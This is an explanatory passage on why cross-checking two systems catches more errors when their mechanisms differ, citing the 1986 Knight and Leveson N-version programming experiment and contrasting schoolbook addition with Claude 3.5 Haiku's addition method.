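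Whether two systems share a mechanism matters most when engineers use one to check the other. Suppose each system makes an error on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01% of inputs. But if the same mechanism causes the errors in both, they could give the same wrong answers on the full 1%, and comparing their answers would not reveal the errors. Programs written by different people can also share errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain.

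Comparing the answers of two systems catches more errors if the systems use different mechanisms. For example, a system that adds by the schoolbook method and one that uses Claude 3.5 Haiku's method can make different mistakes on the same sum, and the disagreement would reveal that at least one is wrong. But if a step is task-inherent, every system that does the task must include it, so engineers can only vary how each system carries out the step and hope that the versions fail on different inputs.
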